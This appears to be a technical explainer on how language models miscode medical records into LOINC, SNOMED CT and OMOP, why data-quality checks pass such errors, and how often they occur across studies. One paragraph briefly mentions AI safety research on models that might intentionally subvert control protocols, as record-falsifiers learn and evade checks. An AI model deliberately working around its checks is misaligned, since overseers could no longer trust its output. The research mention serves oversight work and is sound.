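# Detecting silent semantic errors when language models transform records for downstream decisions

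## What is a silent semantic error in a transformed record?

A silent semantic error is a mistake that changes what a record means but leaves it well formed and believable, so no automatic check rejects it. Such errors can arise whenever software converts data from one form to another. Organisations now use language models for much of this work, such as turning clinical notes into billing codes or contracts into tables. The people and programs that act on the results usually do not see the originals.

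A record is a unit of data about one thing, such as a lab result, a diagnosis, a contract or a job posting. Organisations write the same fact in different ways, so combining their records requires a shared vocabulary and a shared layout. The vocabulary is a terminology, a controlled list in which every concept has a code. Medical terminologies include SNOMED CT for clinical concepts, LOINC for lab tests and ICD for diagnoses. The layout is a common data model, a fixed set of tables and standard codes that many sources can share, such as OMOP, which researchers use for health data. A pipeline is the chain of programs that carries records from their source to the people who use them. Any step that rewrites a record is a transformation, and a mapping is the choice of a target code or field for a source term.

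Language models work at several points along such a chain. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes models that read doctors' notes, extract the diagnoses and propose billing codes. In *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built LabBridge, a system that takes a hospital's own name for a lab test, in Chinese or English, and picks a LOINC code for it. In *SINT-Flow* (2026), models match the columns of different tables, which includes determining whether a column headed "venue" belongs to an event, a place or both. The model in *EcoTable* (2026) writes small programs that convert the values in one table to match those in another.

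### Form, meaning and use

The distinction between well-formed data and true data predates these systems. *Data quality* (2015), part 8 of the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 8000 series, separates three levels of quality. Syntactic quality is the degree to which data conform to their specified syntax; a file that fits its schema has it. Semantic quality is the degree to which data correspond to what they represent. Pragmatic quality is the degree to which data suit a particular purpose; an expired record can lack it even if every word is correct.

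ISO sets six criteria for semantic quality and illustrates each with a faulty employee register. The right-hand column below applies the same criteria to a database of lab results.

| Criterion | Violation in an employee register | Counterpart in lab data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapped completely | The register omits an employee | A result never reaches the database |
| Mapped consistently | One employee has two numbers | One result appears as two conflicting rows |
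| Mapped meaningfully | A number belongs to no employee | A row corresponds to no test |
| Mapped unambiguously | Two employees share a number | One row stands for two patients' results |
| Entities mapped correctly | Two employees have each other's numbers | Two patients have each other's results |
| Properties mapped correctly | An employee's address is wrong | A result has the wrong specimen |

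Checking any of this means comparing the data with the real-world facts they describe. In a note to the standard, ISO says a complete check is often "close to an impossible task" and allows sampling and statistical methods to give a probabilistic view instead. Another note recommends comparing the data with a "trusted surrogate", such as a verified electronic copy.

For a transformation, the source record is the obvious surrogate for the facts it describes. It is available when the patient or the test tube usually is not, though it may never have been verified. Given a source record *s*, an output *t* and the set *C* of automatic checks that the pipeline runs, *t* is a silent semantic error if it passes every check in *C* but differs in meaning from *s* in a way that matters for its use.

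*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of language-model agents in e-commerce, defines a silent error similarly, as a tool's result that differs from the correct one in task-relevant meaning but remains plausible, fits the schema and carries no failure signal. Under that definition, whether a result is plausible is a matter of judgement. Writing out *C* replaces that judgement with whatever the pipeline actually tests, which may be very little.

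The same distinction applies when models write code to process data. *Data Agents* (2026) separates syntactic errors, such as a parameter in the wrong format, from semantic ones, such as filtering on the wrong attribute. In *EcoTable*, code with a syntax mistake fails when it runs, but a transformation that treats two distinct legal entities in corporate tax filings as one runs without raising an error and adds their finances together. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives a clinical example in which a query selects patients by visit date when the question was about diagnosis date.

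### A urine test with a blood code

Suppose a hospital's lab system holds the result "glucose, urine", 250 mg/dL. The name is realistic. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) reports codes collected from five American medical centres, one of which had a test called "Glucose, urine" under the LOINC code 2350-7. That code is correct, since LOINC lists it as glucose in urine, by mass per volume.

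Suppose the pipeline instead assigns 2345-7, which is also a real code. LOINC's *Deprecated Glucose [Mass/volume] in Serum or Plasma*, the entry for a retired duplicate, directs users to 2345-7 as the code for glucose in serum or plasma, the liquid part of blood. Find-A-Code's *Glucose [Mass/volume] in Serum or Plasma*, a copy of the full LOINC entry, lists it as active. A LOINC code has six attributes, and these two codes differ in one.

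| Attribute | 2350-7 (right) | 2345-7 (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | Glucose | Glucose |
| Property | Mass concentration | Mass concentration |
| Time | Point in time | Point in time |
| System (specimen) | Urine | Serum or plasma |
| Scale | Quantitative | Quantitative |
| Method | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Example unit | mg/dL | mg/dL |

The wrong code passes a lookup because it exists, and the unit fits it. The number is also plausible for blood glucose. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) gives correction rules for a database of about 10 million cancer patients, with a reasonable blood glucose range of 40 to 400 mg/dL. A later rule that flags possible diabetes at a serum glucose of 200 mg/dL or more will flag this patient, who may not have diabetes. Some heart and kidney drugs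 push glucose into the urine while blood glucose stays normal, but the converted record no longer contains the word "urine", which would lead a doctor to consider those drugs.

Much software relies on the code in this way without checking it. *Semantic integration of clinical laboratory tests from electronic health records* describes an algorithm that compares a coded result with its normal range and converts it into a standard term for the patient's abnormality. UVM Labs' catalogue entry for a hospital urine test, *Test Code LAB15179 GLUCOSE, URINE, RANDOM*, gives the normal range for glucose as under 30 mg/dL. If the record includes that range, the algorithm labels a result of 250 "high", which is correct for urine, but then applies the label to blood glucose.

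Rule-based software can also make this mistake. The matching rules in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which use no model at that step, generate variants of a test's name by stripping words such as "urine" from the front. Where several codes match, they take the serum or plasma one, so a finding called "urine glucose" could well be coded as 2345-7, which is for serum or plasma. LOINC ranks the serum test sixth among common lab tests in the United States and the urine test 1,250th, so any matcher that favours common codes tends to choose the serum code. People make this mistake too. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* lists a wrong specimen attribute among the reasons hospitals' own LOINC choices were discordant.

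### Silence depends on the checks

Whether anyone notices the wrong code depends on the pipeline. LabBridge checks that a code has the right format and exists in LOINC. Wu and colleagues, whose best configuration still miscoded about one test name in ten, state that this check verifies structure, not meaning. They class a blood code on a urine test as a major error, but their own validation step would pass that code regardless of the number attached.

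The rules of Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson also cover the unit and the number. Suppose a healthy patient's urine glucose of 12 mg/dL is given the code for blood glucose. A range check can flag it because it is below the floor of 40, but the same wrong mapping passes at 250 mg/dL. The check therefore catches the harmless errors and misses the ones that trigger the diabetes rule. If an analyst reviewed the rejected records and saw thousands of "serum" glucose values near zero, they would probably trace the cause.

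A unit check can even hide a specimen error. When a result coded as glucose by mass in blood arrives in mmol/L, a unit of molar concentration, the rules change the code to glucose by moles in blood. If the sample were urine, the code and unit would now agree, but the specimen would still be wrong. The paper describing the framework acknowledges that it has trouble correcting the specimen when two kinds of sample share similar units. Comparing the specimen in the source with the specimen attribute of the code would catch all these cases, provided the source gives the specimen where the check can read it.

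Visible errors are those that an automatic check can reject without consulting the source. The models in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* often produced malformed JSON, the structured text format that the next program required, with missing commas or chatty notes at the end. Forcing the output into a fixed structure largely fixed this but did not correct errors in meaning, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be silent. A check can also reject a code whose meaning is correct. For example, a check for active codes will reject the retired LOINC code 6777-7, even though it means exactly the same as 2345-7. Health-data teams commonly sort such checks under the Kahn framework of conformance, completeness and plausibility, and the urine result can satisfy all three.

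### Neighbouring problems

Some records are wrong before they are transformed. If a nurse labels a tube of blood as urine, a correct transformation will still produce a false urine result. The data fail ISO's criteria because they do not match the patient, but comparing output with source cannot reveal the error because it is already in the source. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson found many records whose unit had lost its prefix, with g/dL in place of mg/dL. Their rules correct the unit and log the original. If a model made the same correction without a log, the record might be closer to the truth, but a reviewer could not tell the correction from an invention.

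A silent semantic error does not require intent, but deliberate falsification can produce identical data. A clinic that recoded urine results as serum to justify a payment would produce the same row as a careless mapping. However, people who falsify records can learn which checks exist and work around them. Some AI safety research deals with models that might do the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes "control" protocols meant to hold up against models that intentionally subvert them.

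Ambiguity is harder to separate from error. *Transfer Learning for FHIR Questionnaire Terminology Binding* (2026) sorts 44 failures of a code-matching model into four groups. In 29.5% of them, the model chose the wrong code from the right family, usually one with the wrong specimen or method. In another 29.5%, the text was too short to determine the code. For example, "PH" could mean the pH of arterial blood or of whole blood, which have separate codes. The scoring counts both groups as failures, though only the first clearly contains mistakes.

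Experts also disagree about the same texts. The two clinical graduates who prepared the answers for Wu and colleagues agreed on 63.4% of them, and most of their disagreements were over fine distinctions between specimen types, such as serum, plasma and whole blood. A senior physician decided the contested cases. Cholan and colleagues found that hospitals and test manufacturers used different codes for 136 of 331 tests, but this does not show how many of the hospitals' codes were wrong.

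A workable definition counts a transformed value as an error if it contradicts the source record, but not if the source leaves the question open. Find-A-Code's *Glucose|MCnc|Urine* lists five LOINC codes for urine glucose by mass per volume, including one for test strips and one for a 24-hour collection. If the hospital's record has no mention of a strip, 2350-7 is the safe choice, and a reviewer might forgive 5792-7, the test-strip code. But 2345-7, the code for glucose in serum or plasma, is indefensible because the record contains the word "urine".

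That line has to be drawn using the whole source record, not just the fragment that the model received. The facts that determine a LOINC code are often in separate fields, such as the test name, unit, panel and sample. The sample mapping table in *lab*, a software package for preparing lab records, has the label "Glucose" in one column and the fluid "Blood" in another. If a pipeline passes only the label to the model, a urine test and a blood test can produce the same input. That input is ambiguous because the pipeline left out the fluid, but a serum code on a urine test is still an error.

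### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable when outputs are too numerous or too hard to judge for people to check each one. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which considers systems whose true objective is impractical to evaluate often, so supervisors must combine a few full evaluations with many easier but imperfect ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on difficulty, defining the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

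"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot whose owner could spend hours inspecting the office but mostly relies on a quick signal, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Record transformation closely fits this example. Schema, unit and range checks are quick signals, while comparing the output with the source is the full inspection. The database that Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson worked on held 6.34 billion lab records. One person checking a record every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 2,000 years to inspect them all.

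Checking takes less work when one decision covers many records. In the English data that Wu and colleagues used, 288 test names accounted for over 99.9% of about 10.6 million lab records, and a specialist could review 288 mappings in a few days. However, one bad mapping would corrupt every record under that test name. When a model reads each clinical note or contract individually, there is no such short list to check, so reviewers again face the full volume of records.

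*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales badly when a system works faster than people can review it or outside the reviewer's expertise. The graduates' 63.4% agreement suggests that lab coding can be hard for a reviewer even without time pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known work on how people could oversee large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces. Records are probably easier to check. A person with the right training can often tell whether one is correct by comparing two lines, and statistical theory describes how far off an estimate is likely to be under the sampling that ISO allowed in 2015.

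## How often do language models assign the wrong code, and in what ways?

The error rate depends mostly on whether the model recalls codes from memory or picks them from a list, and on who decided what the right codes were. In recent studies, from 10% to more than 80% of the codes that models gave differed from the reference standard, the set of answers that researchers mark against. Fewer codes were badly wrong, mostly about one in ten or fewer where researchers separated them from near misses.

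*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024) tested language models on billing codes. Models have changed a lot since then, but those that don't look codes up still produce some that do not exist.

### Codes from memory

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding hospital discharge summaries in SNOMED CT. The test used 68 of the data set's 272 summaries, and those 68 contained 24,087 coded phrases. The other 204 were for training conventional systems. Each model was tested in four set-ups.

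| Set-up | The model's task | Non-existent codes, as a share of all outputs | Non-existent codes, as a share of distinct codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw note | Find the medical phrases, give their exact character positions and code them | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% |
| Quoted phrases | Find the phrases, quote them and code them | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% |
| Given phrases | Code phrases that the researchers had marked | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% |
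| Retrieval | Find the phrases, then choose among five codes that a search returned | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% |

The paper's headline figure, 20 to 55%, counts each distinct code once, however often it appears. Invented codes make up a much smaller share of all outputs, 11 to 19%, because most of them appeared only a few times, while a common real code can recur hundreds of times. The lower figure is the one that matters to someone who receives the data.

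Models invented codes slightly more often when the phrases were marked for them than when they chose which phrases to quote, probably because a model choosing its own phrases can skip the hard ones. The instructions for the marked phrases also required a numeric code for every item, with no option to decline.

Nearly all of these invented codes are visible errors. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit computed from the digits before it, and the models usually got it wrong. The paper's results table implies that 96 to 99% of the distinct non-existent codes broke a formatting rule, although its conclusion puts malformed codes at about a third of the erroneous ones. A few lines of arithmetic would reject the malformed codes without consulting the terminology.

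Other faults are harder to see because the codes are real. Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes had been retired. Some came from the wrong edition, because national bodies and companies add their own sets of codes, called extensions, to SNOMED CT. Without retrieval, each model mixed codes from between two and ten extensions. Claude Opus 4.6 with given phrases used the fewest, but it still combined codes from Britain's National Health Service with codes from Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. These codes have valid check digits and defined meanings, but a hospital that uses a different edition may be unable to interpret them. A lookup detects them only if it searches the right release.

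GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a LOINC code when instructed to use SNOMED CT. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave 787-2, LOINC's code for one way of measuring that volume. It also gave 33728-7 for the same abbreviation, which is the code for the maximum dimension of a tumour.

MCV appears on routine blood counts, as do most of the other abbreviations for which the models invented the most codes, such as WBC, MCH and RDW. Born and colleagues found almost no relation between how common a concept is and how often the models invented a code for it (a correlation of −0.04). The models did only slightly worse on more specific concepts. An auditor who checked only rare terms would therefore miss most of the invented codes.

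### Real codes that do not match

Language models assign a real but wrong code more often than they invent one. For the given phrases, Born and colleagues report the share of codes that do not exist and the share that match the reference. The remaining codes exist but do not match.

| Model | Does not exist | Exists but does not match | Matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
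| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

For every code it invented, Claude Opus 4.6 assigned three real codes that the reference did not support. If a pipeline deleted all the invented codes, 48% to 65% of the remaining codes would still differ from the reference, and a lookup would not catch them because they are real codes.

With retrieval, the model first listed the phrases, a search returned the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose one. Invented codes almost disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each of the two Claude models, but only 16 to 20% of the outputs matched the reference.

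It is unclear whether retrieval helped the models choose codes with the right meaning, because the paper's two measures conflict. Precision, the share of outputs that are right, was 68 to 72% when the models quoted their own phrases and coded from memory, and much lower with retrieval. But a second score, which measures how much of the text the model and the reference assign to the same concept, rose from 5–9% to 12–15% with retrieval. It is safe to conclude that retrieval stopped the models from inventing codes but left many mismatches.

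The search compared only the phrase, without its sentence, with the official full names of concepts, so an abbreviation such as "Plt" (platelets) gave it very little to match. If the right concept was not among the five results, the model could only decline or choose a wrong one.

There are other reasons to be careful with the mismatch figures. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to revise the reference. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then removed 13% of the revised labels, some of them wrongly. The researchers acknowledge that the revision favours Emtelligent's product, and they grey out the product's scores. The revision also lowers the general models' scores for reasons that have little to do with meaning. For example, the original data set coded "Creat" in one note as a creatinine measurement, but the revision changed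 this to a serum creatinine measurement, so a model that gave the original answer would now be marked wrong.

The figures for invented codes do not have this weakness, since a code either exists in the release or does not. But both sets of figures may be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models, and the researchers ran these three without extended reasoning because it had lowered accuracy in their trials.

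The language models still compare unfavorably with older technology. KIRI, an open-source system built around a dictionary, reached 77% precision and 78% recall (the share of the reference's phrases that it coded correctly), and it cannot invent codes. However, it had the advantage of being trained on the revised labels.

### What better search and shorter lists can do

Results on a similar task are better, though still not good, when the search is stronger and people make the reference. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, coded outpatient notes in a mixture of Thai and English. Two informaticians coded the test set of 200 notes and 5,700 phrases, and a physician reviewed their work. One program retrieved candidate concepts and a second re-ranked them.

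The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 46.5% precision, or 57.0% when close relatives of the right concept were counted as correct. Part of the shortfall arose before coding, because about 13% of the phrases Gemini picked out did not correspond to anything in the reference. Having a language model choose among the candidates, instead of taking the top-ranked one, raised GPT-4.1's precision only from 40.6% to 41.7%.

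The high scores come from narrower tasks. LabBridge, the lab-test system from Wu and colleagues, assigned the correct code to up to 90% of test names. GPT-4o, answering from memory, scored 26% on the Chinese names and 21% on the English ones, and two small open models scored zero. The same small models reached 81 to 83% within LabBridge. Almost all of that gain came from retrieval. Without the search for candidate codes, DeepSeek-V3, the best-performing model, fell from 90% to 19% in Chinese and 7% in English.

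The length of the list matters nearly as much. When LabBridge had to choose from all 104,054 LOINC codes instead of 1,487 common ones, its accuracy fell to 41% in Chinese and 39% in English. Some of the codes newly counted as wrong must be near-duplicates of the right one, since the full list has many variants of each test. But a hospital that needs uncommon codes cannot use the short list, so it should not expect 90% accuracy.

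Wu and colleagues also graded the errors, counting one as major if the model chose the wrong substance or an unrelated code, such as a blood code for a urine test. The three best models made major errors on under 9% of English names and under 12% of Chinese names. These limits do not establish the paper's claim that most of the errors were minor, because the same models got 10 to 13% of names wrong in total, so most of their errors could have been major.

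These results count each name once, however many records it appears in. On the Chinese data, LabBridge scored 85% on the most common 30% of names and 93% on the rarest 30%, because common tests such as potassium come in several near-identical versions for serum, plasma and whole blood. The error rate per record could therefore be higher than the error rate per name.

Kakao Healthcare, a Korean company, built a tool that maps hospitals' local codes to SNOMED CT and tested it on about 173,000 diagnosis and surgery codes. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine university hospitals in four networks. GPT-4o translates each Korean term, and the software looks for an identical SNOMED CT description or, failing that, the one closest in meaning. The tool's first suggestion was right for 60 to 73% of terms.

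The researchers then added mappings that people at the other hospitals had already confirmed, and accuracy rose to between 65% and 98.5%. Two networks reached 97% or more, but there the tool was mostly reusing human answers. About 95% or more of the terms in those networks were word-for-word identical to a confirmed one, probably because the hospitals use the same record software. In the other two networks, which had fewer identical terms, accuracy was 65% to 81%. The paper gives no severity ratings for the errors, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining ones would do harm.

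### When an invented code is real

Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, show how much coding errors depend on the numbering scheme. They built an agent that maps medical terms to OMOP concepts and must look up each one in Athena, the online OMOP vocabulary. When they first ran it on 48 drug names with the lookup switched off, it got none right. Five of the identifiers it gave did not exist, and the other 43 were real but belonged to a different concept from the one the model had named.

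This is nearly the reverse of what happened with SNOMED CT, where a misremembered code produces a visible error. An OMOP identifier is a plain number with no check digit, so a misremembered one will often match a real concept, which makes the error silent. In this test, the output also included the concept's name, which revealed the mismatch. A pipeline that stored only the number would have had nothing to compare it with.

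With the lookup on, all 48 identifiers were valid. The researchers then tested the agent on 150 terms for measurements, procedures and drugs that a Texas health system had already mapped by hand. Medical experts who had not made the hand mappings rated both those and the agent's as completely wrong, usable or optimal. Both methods gave a valid code for 142 terms. Of these, the agent's code was completely wrong for 12 (8.5%) and optimal for 99 (69.7%).

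The paper says the system eliminates hallucination, which is fair if hallucination means identifiers that do not exist. However, 12 of the 142 terms were mapped to valid identifiers that were completely wrong, and a lookup does not prevent such errors. With so few terms, the true rate of completely wrong mappings could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%.

### The kinds of mistake

Two published error counts come close to a general classification of coding errors. For one of them, Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, asked models to list the codes for the drugs and outcomes in 46 studies of medicines. Of the 477 code mappings, 364 did not match the codes in the study protocols. Only 5 of those 364 errors (1.4%) were malformed or non-existent codes.

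Most of the errors (268) were omissions, in which the model left out a code that the protocol included. That figure is weak evidence of how well models convert records, because the models never saw the protocols. They worked from each study's title and their own earlier answers, so many omissions were failures to guess what the researchers had chosen. But omissions are also common when the model has the source. Gemini correctly coded only 43% of the phrases in the Thai notes, and in the SNOMED CT study the models that quoted their own phrases missed between 45% and 68% of those in the reference. Omissions can be hard to notice, because a table that lists only three of the four conditions in a note can still have no errors in any row.

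Excluding omissions, the models supplied 209 codes. Of these, 113 matched the reference and 62 belonged to a different coding system. Zhang and colleagues treat the 62 as a difference of convention, since the models mostly gave a concept's own SNOMED CT or drug-terminology number where the reference used OMOP's number. That leaves 34 other errors. Eighteen of them (8.6% of the codes supplied) were well-formed codes from the right terminology but unrelated to the concept. Nine were too broad, five were malformed, and two mixed up related categories, such as a drug's ingredient and the product that contains it.

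Codes that are too narrow are rare in that count but make up most of the errors in another. In *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Kokash, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a search proposed standard terms for records of pregnancies and births, and GPT-4o accepted or rejected each of the 1,401 proposed pairs. A physician disagreed with 98 of the acceptances. In 57 of these, the standard term was narrower than the record, and in 27 it was a different condition.

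Codes that are too broad affect a record differently from codes that are too narrow. In the Thai study, a model coded the medicinal fungus lingzhi as "Mushroom" because SNOMED CT had no closer concept. This loses detail, but lingzhi is still a mushroom. One of the pairs that GPT-4o accepted turned "Respiratory" into "Respiratory infections", which adds a cause that nobody recorded. Because of this difference, the instructions to GPT-4o allowed broader terms and ruled out narrower ones. Under the definition of a silent semantic error, a broad code is an error only if the lost detail matters for the data's use, whereas a narrow code adds a new claim to the record.

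Some of the other accepted pairs look almost right. "APGAR score minute 1", a newborn's health score one minute after birth, became "10-minute APGAR score of 1", which describes a baby in grave condition ten minutes after birth. "Congenital laryngomalacia", a floppy larynx present from birth, became the acquired form. The two terms in each pair share nearly all their words, so a search that ranks candidates by similarity will tend to put such matches near the top.

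The table lists the main kinds of wrong code. The last column assumes a lookup that checks only whether a code exists in the pipeline's required terminology.

| Error | Example | Count | Would a lookup catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | A condition in the note has no code | 268 of 364 errors (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| Wrong coding system | A LOINC code in a SNOMED CT field | 62 of 364 errors (Zhang and colleagues) | Usually |
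| Too broad | Lingzhi coded as "Mushroom" | 9 of 364 errors (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| Too narrow | "Respiratory" coded as "Respiratory infections" | 57 of 98 wrong acceptances (Kokash and colleagues) | No |
| Wrong specimen or substance | Mucus threads in urine coded as protein in urine | With unrelated codes, under 9% of English and 12% of Chinese test names (Wu and colleagues) | No |
| Unrelated but well formed | The start of a treatment in the first trimester coded as "Late first trimester onset" | 18 of 364 errors (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
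| Malformed or non-existent | A SNOMED CT code with a wrong check digit | 5 of 364 errors (Zhang and colleagues); 11–19% of outputs without retrieval (Born and colleagues) | Yes |

In the mucus example, a translation service mistranslated the Chinese for "mucus threads in urine" as "Mucilaginous proteinuria". Every later step worked as designed, and LabBridge found a valid code for protein in urine.

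Models also make mistakes when they match whole fields. *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models* (Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek could match the field names of four common data models to the equivalent fields in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. Each language model matched all 287 source fields three times in early 2025. Of the 2,583 matches, 314 (12%) were wrong.

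The researchers attribute 42% of the errors to confusion between related meanings. In one, the model assigned the date of a procedure to the field for the end of the period in which it took place. Another 28% were structural, such as putting the identifier of the doctor who performed a procedure in the field for the procedure's identifier. Ambiguous names such as "code" accounted for 18%, and different names for the same thing for the remaining 12%. All the wrong targets were ordinary fields from the list. One such wrong match misplaces every value in a column.

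The answers also varied between runs. For Sentinel, a data model for monitoring the safety of medicines, ChatGPT found the right match in at least one of three runs for 90% of fields, but in all three for only 23%. A single accuracy test may therefore not predict how the same model will handle the same input next time.

### What counts as wrong

All of these rates are calculated as if the reference were correct, but people who code the same text often disagree. Weissenbacher, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations*, describe a 2023 contest in which systems had to code physicians' descriptions of children's physical features. Five annotators, four of them physicians, prepared the answers, and at least two of them coded each of 890 descriptions. Their agreement was 0.844 by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.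 The winning system, which used GPT-4, scored 0.82 against the final answers. On a task like this, a system cannot score much above 0.84 without learning the habits of the particular people who wrote the reference. In the lab-test study by Wu and colleagues, the two annotators often disagreed and a senior physician settled their disputes, so a score of 90% partly reflects agreement with that physician.

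Human mappings already in use can be worse than a model's. In the Texas study, experts judged 35 of the 142 existing mappings in a working database (24.6%) to be completely wrong, nearly three times the agent's number. Each expert scored a different half of the terms, so Ahn and colleagues could not measure how often two experts would agree, but the gap is still large. If the researchers had used the existing mappings as the reference standard, they would have counted many of the agent's improvements as errors.

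An expert's verdict can also change. The physician who reviewed GPT-4o's decisions accepted 18 pairs that the model had rejected, but withdrew 11 of those acceptances after Kokash and colleagues restated the rule about narrower terms and asked for a second look. The physician had used common sense about the study, while the model had applied the written rule more strictly. For example, the physician had considered a record of severe bleeding in the brain's ventricles close enough to "Grade IV" because grade IV is severe.

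Official maps also disagree with each other. In *Quality issues on mappings between ICD10 and SNOMED CT*, Reynares and Splendiani compared two widely used sources that link ICD-10 diagnoses to SNOMED CT concepts. One comes from OHDSI, the research community that maintains OMOP, and the other from SNOMED International, which owns SNOMED CT. To keep the comparison simple, they used only the 1,747 ICD-10 codes that each source links to a single concept. The two sources link 481 of these codes (27.5%) to different concepts.

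Level of detail accounted for 47% of the differences. For example, OHDSI maps "coronavirus as the cause of diseases classified to other chapters" to any disease caused by a coronavirus, while SNOMED International maps it to pneumonia caused by a human coronavirus. Another 10% were sibling concepts, and about 2% were plain errors in which OHDSI pointed to concepts that were not valid in the releases compared. The researchers have not yet explained 37% of the differences.

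The 27.5% probably overstates how often an official map is mistaken. SNOMED International designed its map to run from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, and the comparison uses it in reverse. It is reasonable to file a coronavirus pneumonia under a general coronavirus code, but a record with that code need not be a pneumonia. OHDSI deliberately uses a broader concept when no exact one exists, so "Bitten by goose" becomes "Peck by bird". A pipeline that doesn't account for these purposes can still produce wrong records from a sound map. A model trained or marked on one map would appear wrong about a quarter of the time when judged by the other.

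In most of these studies, therefore, "wrong" means "not identical to the reference", a much wider category than silent semantic error. Exact matching penalises a valid code with a slightly different scope as heavily as a tumour code assigned to a blood count. In the paper by Born and colleagues, Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial coding service, scored an F1 of 0.25% when only its first answer counted and 22% when any of its top five did. The researchers note that its first answer was often valid but had a different scope, such as "Adverse reaction" for "Adverse reaction to drug".

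A wrong reference code can also hide a model's error. If the reference has a blood code on a urine test and the model gives the same code, the silent semantic error counts as a success. Agreement with a reference measures errors well only if somebody has checked the reference against the source.

Studies that graded or sorted the errors give a better idea of how common serious ones are. The OMOP agent was completely wrong on 8.5% of terms. In the study of drug protocols, 8.6% of the codes supplied were well formed but unrelated to the concept. LabBridge's best models made major errors on under 9% of the 288 English test names, which is at most 25 names. These figures come from different tasks and old models, and their closeness may be partly chance. They are also averages over terms, not records.

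## Why do standard data-quality checks pass wrong records?

Most data-quality checks compare the converted data with a rule, such as a list of permitted codes, or with other converted data, but not with the source record. A wrong code will therefore pass if it is permitted and the values recorded under it are plausible.

### The Kahn framework

Health-data networks used to describe their checks in different terms. In *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework*, Kahn, Callahan and colleagues (2016) sorted these checks into three categories. Conformance means values have the required format and structure, completeness means the expected values are present, whatever they are, and plausibility means the values are believable. An organisation can assess each by verification, comparing the data with its own rules and expectations, or by validation, comparing them with an outside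 source.

| Category | Example of verification | Example of validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformance | Every doctor's specialty is on the list of valid specialties | The database's body mass index figures match those from a trusted outside program |
| Completeness | Every patient has a recorded sex | The database has as many cancer cases as a cancer registry has for the same patients |
| Plausibility | No hospital visit ends before it starts | The share of patients with diabetes is close to the known rate in the population |

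The same project's full report, *Developing Standards for Improving Measurement and Reporting of Data Quality*, defines plausibility as the "believability or correctness" of data, but data can be believable and wrong, like the urine glucose result with a blood code. Comparing each record with its source would test correctness. The framework allows for this under validation, but the checks that organisations actually run leave it out.

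### Three automatic checks

OHDSI's *DataQualityDashboard* is a free program that tests databases in the OMOP format. One of its 24 templates counts the records where a chosen field has a value below a chosen limit. Filling in year of birth and 1850 creates one check, and filling in a prescription's days of supply and zero creates another. Filling the templates with OMOP's tables, fields and concepts produces about 4,000 checks, which the program sorts by Kahn's categories.

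Each check calculates the percentage of records that break its rule and fails if that percentage is above a threshold. OHDSI's *DQD Failure Thresholds* describes the threshold as the percentage of failed records the user is willing to accept. Suppose the program tests that urine result, 250 mg/dL recorded under the blood code 2345-7.

The check for a valid standard concept is the strictest of the three. OHDSI defines it as looking up each code in OMOP's vocabulary table and counting those that are retired or non-standard. The threshold is 0%, so a single such code fails the check. The code 2345-7 passes because it is active and standard, and the code for potassium would pass for the same reason. The check uses only the code and the vocabulary table, so it ignores the OMOP row's field for the source's own term, which may contain the words "glucose, urine".

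According to OHDSI's change log, before version 2.8.0 this check missed codes that were valid but not standard, which it was supposed to catch.

The plausible-sex check looks for contradictions such as prostate cancer in a woman. OHDSI lists four versions, for conditions and procedures specific to each sex. Each fails if more than 5% of the relevant records belong to patients of the wrong sex. None covers lab results, so the check never runs on the glucose test. Adding lab tests would not help here, because both sexes have glucose tests of blood and urine.

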